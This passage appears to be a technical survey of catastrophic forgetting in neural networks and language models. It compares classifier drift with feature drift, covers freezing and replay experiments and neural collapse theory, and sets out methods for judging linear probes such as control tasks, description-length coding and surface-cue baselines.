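Palit and colleagues found such a shift in small transformers trained on invented biographies. They split the possible answers, such as home towns, into one half for group A and another for group B, then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Recall of group B was mostly unaffected at first. Subtracting the average change in the scores of group A's facts removed the collapse and left only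 the slow decline.

That subtraction does not by itself show that the features were responsible, because drifting class vectors also change the scores of all old inputs by a similar amount, since the old inputs share a direction. Two other interventions give stronger evidence because they leave the trained output layer unchanged. In the two-layer network, undoing only the shared part of the first layer's update restored recall almost completely. In OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model with a billion parameters, Palit and colleagues removed the single direction that accounted for most of the change in each weight matrix of the transformer blocks. This largely eliminated the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

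### Telling the two apart

Classifier drift and feature drift need different remedies, but either can produce a probe gap. Either can also produce a large moving distance, because that measure depends only on the angles between class vectors and features. In the worked example, the moving distance is 0.53 when the class vectors move and 1.52 when the features move.

A more useful quantity is the margin, the old class's score minus the new class's score on an old input. Write $a = w_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{new}}$ for the difference between the class vectors, and mark the values after later training with a prime. The margin then changes by

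$$a' \cdot z' - a \cdot z = (a' - a)\cdot z + a' \cdot (z' - z).$$

The term $(a' - a)\cdot z$ is the effect of classifier drift on the old features, and $a' \cdot (z' - z)$ is the effect of feature drift under the new classifier. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) uses the same split for layers inside a network. If the output layer is frozen, only feature drift remains, and the margin changes by exactly $a \cdot (z' - z)$. Features can therefore drift far at right angles to $a$ without changing the margin, but even a small drift against $a$ can make the model answer incorrectly.

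Researchers can test classifier drift and feature drift separately if they have a copy of the model saved just after the old task. If the old encoder paired with the new classifier fails on the old task, classifier drift is enough to cause the failure. If the new encoder paired with the old classifier fails, feature drift is enough. Both pairings may fail, or both may succeed even though the final model fails. The second result can occur if each kind of drift uses up only part of the margin.

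Some experiments do half of this test by allowing only one kind of drift, and they show that either kind can cause forgetting on its own. Liu and Huang froze BERT, so only the classifier could drift, and the model forgot severely. In image networks with a separate output layer for each task, training on later tasks normally leaves the old output layers unchanged, so only feature drift can reduce accuracy on the old tasks. Davari and colleagues used this set-up and saw observed accuracy on the first task fall by 61 points. Wu froze the output layer in much larger language models, and they forgot too. The amount they forgot correlated with how far the features of the old tasks' inputs drifted, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for a 48-layer model and 0.71 for Llama-3-8B.

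When the encoder and classifier train together, how much each one changes probably depends on the training settings. Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for the classifier and 0.00001 for the encoder. With their optimiser, step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so each classifier weight could move about a hundred times as far per step as an encoder weight. The classifier's drift is therefore unsurprising. They also report that the moving distance was even larger with the encoder frozen, which makes sense if only the class vectors can then adjust.

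Tao and colleagues' evidence that points the other way comes from replay. When BERT trained again on stored news articles, the class vectors turned by less than 0.001, while the cones of the news topics turned back towards their class vectors. Each replay covered only about 300 articles, or roughly ten training steps, so the class vectors had little time to move. The result shows how BERT recovers in a few steps, but it doesn't show that the class vectors had stayed still while BERT trained on the thousands of reviews that caused the forgetting.

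### How much of the loss is misalignment

Whichever part moves, the result is readout misalignment, in which the features still separate the classes but the classifier no longer fits them. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of the accuracy loss came from misalignment in a small image network with four convolutional layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with a new output layer for each task, and repeated this five times with different class assignments. They counted the probe gap as misalignment and representation forgetting as true forgetting. Misalignment was the largest part of the loss, and true forgetting was small.

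To find out how the features had moved, they also rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled them after each later task to match the originals as closely as possible, then applied the original output layer. This Procrustes alignment closed about half of the probe gap. The other half must come from changes that bend or unevenly stretch the arrangement of the features but leave the classes linearly separable. A common shift like the one in the biography models is therefore only part of the change in this network. Widening the last hidden layer reduced both misalignment and true forgetting.

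Misalignment and loss of features can also occur together. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracks them separately in a small synthetic model by measuring how well the output layer lines up with each feature, whether the feature's vector shrinks, and whether it overlaps more with other features. A new output layer could fully repair only the misalignment.

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three generative models in sequence on five groups of classification data. They then froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer before testing each task. After sequential fine-tuning, refitting raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 74.7%, compared with 96.4% for joint training, so it recovered about three quarters of the shortfall. It recovered nearly all of the shortfall for methods that use replay or imitate an earlier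 model.

They attribute the remaining quarter to changes in the features, but its size varies widely between datasets. It was close to zero on TACRED and about 44 points on FewRel for all three models. Joint training can't score above 100%, so the refitted models scored at most about 56% on FewRel. Zheng and colleagues' linear probe reached 77.4% on the same dataset with Pythia-410m after sequential fine-tuning. Some of the 44 points may therefore come from how Kim and colleagues refitted the output layer, which had to produce the words of each label instead of choosing from a list of classes.

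## What freezing and replay do to each score

Measuring both scores after a change to the training procedure can test where forgetting happens. If the change raises observed accuracy but leaves probe accuracy unchanged, it has made the classifier better fit features that were already good enough. If probe accuracy also rises, the encoder has kept or learned something it would otherwise lack.

Zheng and colleagues built SEQ* from four such changes and also ran versions without some of them. The table gives observed accuracy for Pythia-410m after the 15 tasks of CLINC150, in a class-incremental test with no stored examples. "Frozen" class vectors train during their own task and stay fixed afterwards.

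| Encoder | Old class vectors | Classifier | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains throughout | Keep training | Linear | 9.3 |
| Trains throughout | Keep training | Cosine | 6.0 |
| Frozen from the start | Keep training | Cosine | 6.1 |
| Trains throughout | Frozen | Cosine | 64.3 |
| Frozen from the start | Frozen | Cosine | 62.7 |
| Frozen after task 1 | Frozen | Linear | 19.1 |
| Frozen after task 1 (SEQ*) | Frozen | Cosine | 76.0 |
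| The same, with future classes allocated in advance | Frozen | Cosine | 84.5 |

### Freezing the encoder or the class vectors

Freezing the encoder rules out representation forgetting, because the features of old inputs cannot change. But when the encoder was frozen and the class vectors could still change, the model ended at 6.1%, slightly below the 6.7% it would get from a perfect score on the newest task and zero on the others. Freezing the old class vectors while the encoder trained gave 64.3%. Freezing the encoder as well lowered the score by 1.6 points.

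So in these runs, drift in the old class vectors caused nearly all the damage, rather than drift in the features. The learning rates favour that result, since the encoder's was a hundred times smaller than the classifier's. With a higher encoder learning rate, the features might move too far for the frozen class vectors to fit them.

The cosine classifier appears to give no benefit in the second row of the table, but it appears to be needed further down. With the encoder frozen after the first task and the old class vectors frozen too, a linear classifier reached 19.1% and a cosine classifier 76.0%. Zheng and colleagues reason that when training can't push the old vectors away, a new class can still outscore the old ones if its vector grows longer, whereas cosine scores don't depend on vector length.

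For example, suppose the old class vector stays at $(2, 1)$, in the same direction as its input $z_{\text{old}} = (1, 0.5)$, and the new class vector is $(k, k)$, in the same direction as $z_{\text{new}} = (1, 1)$.

| Input | Old class, linear | New class, linear | Old class, cosine | New class, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_{\text{old}}$ | 2.5 | $1.5k$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| $z_{\text{new}}$ | 3 | $2k$ | 0.95 | 1.00 |

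The linear classifier gets both inputs right only if $k$ lies between 1.5 and 1.67. A larger $k$ lowers the cross-entropy loss by raising the new class's probability on its own input, so training soon pushes $k$ above 1.67, and the classifier then gets the old input wrong. The cosine classifier gets both right for any positive $k$, but its margin is only 0.05, and features that lie in a narrow cone will often produce margins this small.

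A linear classifier is sometimes a better choice than a cosine classifier. When BERT-base learned to find names in OntoNotes5 with the same freezing and warm-up, the linear classifier scored 67.0 and the cosine classifier 29.1. Every task in such data contains many words that are not names, and these act as old examples during later training. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a cosine classifier only in class-incremental runs with no old data.

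### Warm-up and future classes

Before freezing the encoder, SEQ* trains the whole model on the first task, for three passes over the data with Pythia and one with BERT. This warm-up accounts for the rise from 62.7% to 76.0%. It probably arranged the features so that class vectors fitted one task at a time do better. It can't have worked by making the classes separable, since probe accuracy was about 91% both before any training and after SEQ*.

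On FewRel, the warm-up did improve the features. SEQ* trained its encoder on only the first ten of the 80 relations, but its final probe accuracy was 25 points above the starting level, the same as that of plain sequential fine-tuning on all eight tasks. Training the encoder on the other seven tasks therefore added nothing that a probe could detect.

On each later task, SEQ* trains only that task's class vectors, which is effectively fitting a probe one task at a time. For ten classes and 1,024 features, this means training 10,240 weights.

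Allocating future classes in advance adds another 8.5 points on CLINC150 and 16 on FewRel, though it makes little difference with BERT. For CLINC150, the output layer contains vectors for all 150 classes from the start. During the first task, 140 of these have no examples and serve only as wrong answers, so cross-entropy pushes them away from the first task's features. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this reduces the overlap between class vectors, so that new classes later interfere less with old ones. They treat the method as optional because it requires knowing how many classes will come.

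### The gap that remains

The best version of SEQ* scores below the probe by 6.6 points on CLINC150 and 15.5 on FewRel. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the frozen class vectors, which later training cannot improve. A vector from the first task is never trained on examples from the tenth, so training never adjusts both tasks' vectors together to separate their classes. The probe fits all the classes together. It also uses a linear classifier, and a cosine probe scores lower than a linear one on the same features, so part of the gap comes from SEQ*'s use of a cosine classifier.

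The task-incremental results support this account. When the task of each input is given, SEQ* with a linear classifier on Pythia-410m scores 98% on CLINC150 and 90% on FewRel. The boundaries between classes in the same task are therefore nearly intact, and most errors in the class-incremental test must come from confusing classes in different tasks.

The gap was much larger with the smallest GPT-2, but forgetting had little to do with it. SEQ* reached 4.6% observed accuracy on CLINC150, or 10.2% with future classes allocated, against a probe accuracy of about 87%. When Zheng and colleagues put a cosine classifier on this model, the training loss hardly went down. A classifier that never learned a task leaves the same probe gap as one that learned it and then lost it, and only the observed accuracy measured just after each task distinguishes the two cases. On the large GPT-2, the full method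 reached 87.9%.

SEQ* does poorly when the encoder has to learn. On Few-NERD, which has 66 fine-grained types of name, such as airports and hotels, in 11 tasks, SEQ* scores an F1 of 28.2 with BERT-base. CPFD, which keeps training the encoder but penalises changes in its features, scores 34.7. On OntoNotes5 and I2B2, whose types are coarser, SEQ* scores higher than CPFD by 12 and 29 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training may not have covered the finer types, so an encoder frozen after training on six of them lacks the features for the rest.

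That explanation is plausible, but confirming it requires a probe, and their published probe scores for name-finding cover only OntoNotes5 and I2B2. If the explanation is right, a probe should score higher on CPFD's encoder than on the frozen one. If it scores the same on both, the problem is again in the classifier.

Freezing class vectors also causes problems when classes from different tasks overlap. In a collection of three topic datasets, one task contains the class "Sci/Tech" and another contains "Computers & Internet". Frozen class vectors cannot adjust when a similar class is added, and SEQ* scores 70.6% on this collection, against 74.5% for LAMOL.

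### Replay in BERT

Freezing keeps the old class vectors fixed. Replay lets all the weights change and uses stored examples to realign the classifier and the features.

In their standard schedule, Tao and colleagues trained BERT on 100 stored examples after every 10,000 new ones, which takes four training steps with batches of 32. They also tried intervals of 30,000, 60,000 and 115,000 examples, and no replay at all. Probe accuracy fell slightly at the longer intervals but stayed high even without replay.

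Observed accuracy depends on replay far more. In the BERT-base runs of Zheng and colleagues on CLINC150, storing one example per class, or 1% of the old data, raised it from 11.1% to 63.1%.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment on news articles and Amazon reviews, each replay turned the features of old news articles back towards their class vectors and moved the features of the reviews away from their best position. Both movements became smaller over the three replays, and the region where news and reviews overlapped on two-dimensional maps shrank with each replay.

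Tao and colleagues infer that alternating between old and new data gradually moves the tasks into separate parts of the feature space, which is large enough for both. Between replays, the old features drift again. Observed accuracy on an old task may therefore differ considerably between tests run just before and just after a replay, while probe accuracy should barely change.

### How much replay each score needs

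Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer and found that a moderate buffer did not close the gap between the scores. Small buffers prevented most representation forgetting, but output forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew. They call this difference the replay efficiency gap.

All their experiments used images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on a small version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned two larger pre-trained networks, one of them on bird species. The buffer kept a fixed percentage of each task's data, and every task contributed equally to each training batch. The gap also appeared with three other methods that store old examples.

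One of their runs imitates the way language models have far more possible outputs (the words of the vocabulary) than features. They split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes and reduced the feature vector to ten numbers, so there were ten times as many classes as features. The buffer held 5% of the old data, or 25 images per class.

| Setting | Output forgetting | Representation forgetting | Difference |
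|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

The last column shows how much the probe gap grew, by the identity from the first section. The gap grew most where classes from different tasks compete. In the task-incremental setting, the growth is about as large as the variation between runs, so there may be no real gap there. The probe scores also fell substantially, by 15 to 35 points. Ten features leave little room to represent 100 classes, and a 5% buffer evidently doesn't protect the features well in every network.

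### Neural collapse

To explain the gap, Lanzillotta and colleagues start from a regularity that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When a classification network goes on training after it has fitted its training data perfectly, its features settle into a simple pattern known as neural collapse:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, so the variation within a class approaches zero.
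2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. For $K$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
3. Each class vector lines up with the mean of its class.

The centred class means span a space $S$ of $K-1$ dimensions, called the active subspace. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is a weighted sum of the class vectors, so once those vectors lie in $S$, the gradient does too. Training then moves features only within $S$. The part of a feature vector outside $S$ stays the same, or shrinks under weight decay, which reduces every weight by a small fraction at each step.

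Without replay, $S$ belongs to the newest task alone. The network treats inputs from old tasks much as it would treat pictures of something it had never trained on: their features lose any consistent position within $S$, and what still tells the old classes apart lies outside it. If $m_c$ is the part of an old class's mean outside $S$ when the task's data leave training, Lanzillotta and colleagues show that after $k$ more steps the whole mean has shrunk to

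$$\upsilon^{k}\, m_c, \qquad \upsilon = 1 - \eta\lambda,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. The CIFAR-100 runs used $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, so one step shrinks the mean by a hundred-thousandth. At about 15,600 steps per task, nine more tasks would reduce it to roughly a quarter.

*Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) reports a similar fading in image networks. The paper counts the directions that the classifier needs in a 512-dimensional feature space. In a network trained jointly on all CIFAR-100 classes seen so far, the number rose from about 10 for ten classes to about 80 for a hundred. Under plain fine-tuning, the number of directions with large variance did not grow as classes were added, because the directions for old tasks faded as new ones emerged.

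### Separability with and without replay

Shrinking alone would not hurt a probe, which could make up for it with larger weights. What matters is the distance between two classes compared with their spread, and Lanzillotta and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(c, c') = \frac{\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c + \Sigma_{c'})}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the class means. The denominator sums the variance of both classes over all directions, where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix of class $c$.

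For two old classes that have had no replay for $k$ steps, the ratio is of the order of

$$\frac{\upsilon^{2k}}{\beta_t + \upsilon^{2k}},$$

where $\beta_t$ is the squared length of the centred class means on the current training data. It counts as noise because old inputs still scatter across the active subspace in ways unrelated to their old classes, and the scatter widens as the class means grow.

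Weight decay therefore has two opposing effects. It drives $\upsilon^{2k}$ towards zero, which erases the remaining differences between old classes, but it also limits $\beta_t$, which reduces the noise. Without weight decay, $\upsilon$ is 1, and the ratio falls only if $\beta_t$ grows.

In the class-incremental and task-incremental runs, $\beta_t$ grew with every task because new class vectors start out much shorter than trained ones. Giving the new vectors a matching length stopped the growth but hardly changed forgetting or accuracy, so this source of noise seems to have mattered little.

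A low ratio also can't rule out that two classes are separable, though a high ratio can guarantee it. The denominator includes variance in every direction, but only variance across the boundary between the classes leads to errors. Two classes can lie cleanly on either side of a plane and still have a ratio near zero if they spread widely along it. This may be why Davari and colleagues' ResNet still had a probe accuracy of 64.8% on its first task after nine more tasks without replay.

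To add replay, Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old class as a mixture. A share $\pi$ behaves like current training data and collapses neatly within $S$, and the rest behaves like unfamiliar data. With $r = \pi/(1-\pi)$, the ratio is of the order of

$$\frac{r^2\beta_t + \upsilon^{2k}}{r^2\delta_t + \beta_t + \upsilon^{2k}},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the variation within a class on the training data. In the long run $\delta_t$ and $\upsilon^{2k}$ both vanish, $\beta_t$ cancels, and $r^2$ remains. Any buffer that makes $\pi$ larger than zero therefore keeps the ratio above zero for good.

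This guarantee is modest for small buffers. The value of $r^2$ is 0.012 at $\pi = 0.1$, 1 at $\pi = 0.5$, and 81 at $\pi = 0.9$. In the model, $\pi$ is assumed to rise with buffer size, but the rate isn't derived, so the evidence that small buffers are enough to preserve the features comes from the experiments, not the theorem. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues also prove in *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (2026) that replay doesn't help in every case. The theory also describes training long after the network has fitted its data. The ResNets trained for 200 passes over their first task, whereas Zheng and colleagues' language models mostly trained for five passes over each task.

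### Why a small buffer misleads the classifier

The stored examples keep the old classes separable, but they are also the only data from those classes that the classifier can use to learn the boundary. When the buffer is small, the network trains on the same few inputs so often that their features collapse almost onto the class means, while the features of other inputs from the same classes remain spread out.

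Suppose the stored examples of classes A and B end up at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Any boundary through the origin with normal $(1, m)$ separates them, so the buffer doesn't determine $m$. Now suppose the full set of class A inputs is spread evenly along the line from $(-0.5, -3)$ to $(2.5, 3)$, and the full set of class B inputs along the line from $(-2.5, -3)$ to $(0.5, 3)$. The obvious choice, $m = 0$, misclassifies one in six inputs. A probe trained on the full data learns $m = -0.5$ and classifies them all correctly.

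Lanzillotta and colleagues identify two ways in which the buffer misrepresents the old classes. First, its covariance matrix has too low a rank, so the stored examples show no variation in many directions where the class varies. For example, 25 images can vary in at most 24 directions. This deficit lasts until the buffer holds nearly all the old data, which would explain why observed accuracy recovers so slowly. Second, the buffer's class means lie too far from the centre, because training pushes the stored examples of different classes apart.

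They checked both errors with linear discriminant analysis, which calculates a classifier from class means and a shared covariance matrix. When they replaced the true values one at a time, accuracy on the small ImageNet dropped sharply if the classifier ignored covariance, and dropped further if it used the buffer's means. The classifier did worse than the network's own when the means and covariance both came from the buffer.

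Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that correcting these errors could allow good performance with very little replay, but they leave the correction to future work.

Gu and colleagues' method works on the features instead. While the network learns a new task, they also train a matrix $A$ so that $A z$ stays close to the old encoder's output for the same input. This lets the new features rotate, stretch or spread into unused directions. A linear classifier can adjust for such changes, as it can for the swapped features in the first section. If a vector $w$ separated two old classes, $A^{\top} w$ still separates them. The method therefore protects what a linear probe could find, while the class vectors still have to be refitted with stored examples. Adding it to existing replay methods improved class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by up to 6 to 8 points and also raised probe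 accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues' BERT-base runs with one stored example per class come closest to testing Lanzillotta and colleagues' suggestion in language models. Ordinary replay refits the old class vectors to that single example. Freezing the old vectors instead raised observed accuracy on CLINC150 from 63.1% to 78.1% with the same buffer, and by 2 to 10 points on four other datasets. A frozen vector still reflects all the data from its own task, including variation that one stored example cannot show. Freezing the encoder as well lowered the CLINC150 score to 45.0%, or 69.3% with a warm-up, so letting the features keep changing worked better for BERT on this dataset.

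## How much of the probe's score comes from the probe

A probe's score depends on the probe's own training as well as on the encoder. For Pythia-410m on CLINC150, Zheng and colleagues fit 150 class vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 153,600 weights, to 15,000 labelled requests, 100 per class. By then, the model's own classifier has received no requests from the first task for fourteen tasks.

The probe's score also depends on the order of its training data. Zheng and colleagues mix the examples from all tasks when they fit the probe, and they report that its accuracy drops significantly otherwise. The gradient explains why: training the probe on one task at a time would push its old class vectors away, just as it does in the model's own classifier. Part of every probe gap is therefore the benefit of training a linear layer on all tasks at once. In Liu and Huang's experiment with a frozen BERT,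 that benefit was 54 points on event types.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) acknowledges that a successful probe does not by itself show that a network still has its old knowledge. It therefore combines probes with evidence from saved checkpoints and a test that resets the classifier.

### Is probe accuracy an upper bound?

Zheng and colleagues describe probe accuracy as the upper bound on performance, the score the model would get if its classifier did not forget. To see when this holds, let $A_{\text{best}}$ be the highest test accuracy that any linear classifier could reach on the frozen features. Then

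$$A \le A_{\text{best}} \quad\text{and}\quad A^{*} \le A_{\text{best}},$$

where $A$ is observed accuracy and $A^{*}$ is probe accuracy. Both scores lie under the same ceiling, but nothing in the mathematics puts one above the other. The probe estimates the ceiling from below, and the estimate is good only if the probe has enough data and training.

The probe's accuracy is an upper bound on the observed accuracy of the model's own classifier only if both classifiers are linear, use the same features and choose among the same classes. The last condition fails for most of the CLINC150 run. After the first task, observed accuracy is about 98% over ten classes, while the probe scores about 91% over 150, so the supposed upper bound is 7 points below observed accuracy.

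The ceiling also applies only to the encoder as saved. Different training can raise it, as LAMOL did on FewRel. A classifier that never sees old data again may be unable to reach the ceiling.

### Unequal label sets

The separate probes that Tao and colleagues fit to each dataset have an easier test than BERT's own classifier, which has to choose among 33 classes. (The five datasets have 38 between them, but the Amazon and Yelp reviews share their five grades.) The accuracy of uniform guessing gives a first idea of how unequal the tests are:

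| Test | Classes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, news probe | 4 | 25.0% |
| BERT, probe for either review dataset | 5 | 20.0% |
| BERT, probe for Yahoo questions | 10 | 10.0% |
| BERT, encyclopedia probe | 14 | 7.1% |
| BERT, own classifier | 33 | 3.0% |
| Pythia on CLINC150, own classifier after one task | 10 | 10.0% |
| Pythia on CLINC150, own classifier after four tasks | 40 | 2.5% |
| Pythia on CLINC150, probe at any stage | 150 | 0.7% |

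If later training had removed all topic information from BERT's features, the news probe would still score about 25%. The model's classifier would score zero if it now assigned every article to a review grade. The probe gap would then be about 25 points, even though the features retained nothing about topic.

Guessing accounts for much less of a high score. Guessing accuracy averages 16.4% over the five datasets, and Tao and colleagues' second-lowest average, 75.9%, is 71% of the way from that to a perfect score. The number of competing classes can affect a high score more than guessing does. If the correct class beat each other class 99% of the time, independently, accuracy would be $0.99^{3} = 97\%$ with four classes and $0.99^{32} = 72\%$ with 33. In practice the comparisons are not independent, and good features make most classes from other tasks easy to rule out, so the true difference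 is probably smaller.

There are two simple ways to make the tests equal. One is to use only the four topic scores from BERT's own classifier and compare the result with the news probe. The other is to fit a single probe to all 33 classes and compare it with the full classifier. Only the second comparison includes confusion between tasks.

### Four kinds of probe

"The probe" can also mean several things. Zheng and colleagues compared four:

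| Probe | Class vectors | Score for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fitted to the labels | Inner product with the features |
| Cosine | Fitted to the labels | Cosine of the angle to the features |
| Class-mean | Average features of each class | Inner product or distance |
| Cosine class-mean | Average features of each class | Cosine of the angle to the features |

The linear probe scored significantly higher than the others on every model and dataset. The class-mean probe came last on CLINC150, with the two cosine versions in between.

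The narrow cone explains the last place. Suppose class A has the mean $(10, 1)$ and class B has $(11, -1)$, so that both lie close to the same shared direction. An input from class A with features $(10, 1)$ has an inner product of 101 with its own mean and 109 with the other, so class B wins merely because its mean is longer. Cosines correct the error, at 1.00 against 0.98, but the margin is tiny. A linear probe can learn the vectors $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which ignore the shared direction and give scores of 1 and −1. (Zheng and colleagues describe the class-mean probe in one place as an inner product and in another as Euclidean distance. The two differ when the means have different lengths, and distance would get this example right.)

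They explain the linear probe's first place by how language models are pre-trained. A language model's output layer is linear, and training makes its word vectors nearly perpendicular to the features, so features should be easiest to read with similar vectors. The word vectors also vary in length, which suggests that length carries information, which a cosine probe discards.

Pythia-160m doesn't fit part of this account, because its word vectors point in much the same direction as its features, yet the linear probe still does best. The probe may do best simply because training adjusts its vectors to tell the classes apart, whereas a class mean is computed only from its own class.

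### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

The control task assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever its context. No rule of language predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

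| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on real tags but differ by up to 29 points on random tags, which supports the choice of a linear probe. But the linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right, so linearity alone does not prevent memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is commonly used to constrain probes, mostly failed to help the probes with hidden layers.

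Selectivity can also rank two sets of features in the opposite order from accuracy. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to predict the tag. The same reversal could occur between two checkpoints of one model.

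Sentence classification needs a different control. If each news article gets its own random topic, no probe can do better than chance on new articles, so the random labels have to depend on something that recurs across texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model, and early states succeed more often than late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which shows whether a probe does more than recognise the position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of about 0.28 with a Llama model and 0.26 with a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

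For old news articles, one could group the texts by their most distinctive word and give each group a random topic. The labels and the probe's settings would stay the same at every checkpoint, and selectivity on task $j$ after training on task $i$ would be

$$S(i,j) = A^{*}(i,j) - C(i,j),$$

where $C$ is accuracy on the random topics. If $A^{*}$ stayed at 90% while $C$ rose from 40% to 60%, the steady score would be suspect, because individual words had become easier to read and might now be making up for topic features that were lost.

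*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward memorising, since a word like "love" always gets the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method, which extracts the answer through a learned prompt, scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Features that contain word identity already hold most of the information the control task needs. This makes selectivity doubtful as an absolute measure of a probe, but it is still useful for comparing checkpoints, because the aim there is to measure the change in how readable the words are.

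### How hard the labels are to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating the probe as a way to compress data. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the features, but only the sender has the labels. The better the features predict the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

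In the online version, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its probabilities to encode the next block, train again on everything sent so far, and continue until the data run out. With $K$ classes, $S$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(j)},$$

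where $B_s$ is block number $s$, and $q_s(j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to the correct label of example $j$. A probe that learns from little data gives a short code.

Without compression, the topic labels for 1,000 news articles with four possible topics take 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits in all. The first 100 labels take 200 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct topic of each remaining article, the other 900 labels take 0.15 bits each, and the total is 337 bits. If another probe assigns only 0.5, they take 1 bit each, and the total is 1,100 bits. The two probes might still have the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 articles.

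Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the same real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code, real | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but its code for the random tags was almost twice as long. Eight of the ten probe designs were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but none had a shorter code for them. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different. Code length also separates trained encoders from random ones better than accuracy does.

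The other version of the method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

The online code suits a training sequence because it needs only an ordinary probe. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. The training sets before the last block add up to about one full dataset, so each checkpoint takes roughly as much computation as one normal probe. On CLINC150 the first block would have to be larger, since 0.1% is 15 requests for 150 classes. If the code length for an old task grew from checkpoint to checkpoint while final accuracy stayed level, the old classes would have become harder to learn from the features.

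### Surface cues

A probe may also score well by using information other than the property it was trained to predict. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict a writer's proficiency in a foreign language from Qwen3 models' representations. The probes were accurate on texts from the collections they were trained on but failed on texts from others, which the paper attributes to the probes' reliance on cues such as language and topic.

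A probe's score can be compared with that of a classifier that sees only the words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. The probes got 94.0% of ordinary queries fully right, and a classifier that only counted words got 83.3%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5% and the word counter to 38.6%. The probe evidently uses more than word counts, though its score on ordinary queries overstates how much more. For a news probe, a word-count baseline would score the same at every checkpoint because it doesn't use the encoder.

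A stricter test uses cues that were absent from the probe's training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) ran this test on OLMo-2 1B with pairs of sentences whose moral sense depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. The pairs came in four types of construction, and probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth scored 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a word-based classifier. A continual learning study could train its news probe on articles from some publishers and test it on articles from others.

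Cues can also be visual. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that a probe on an image network scored 45.1% on a class the encoder had never been trained on, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

### Scores that stop changing

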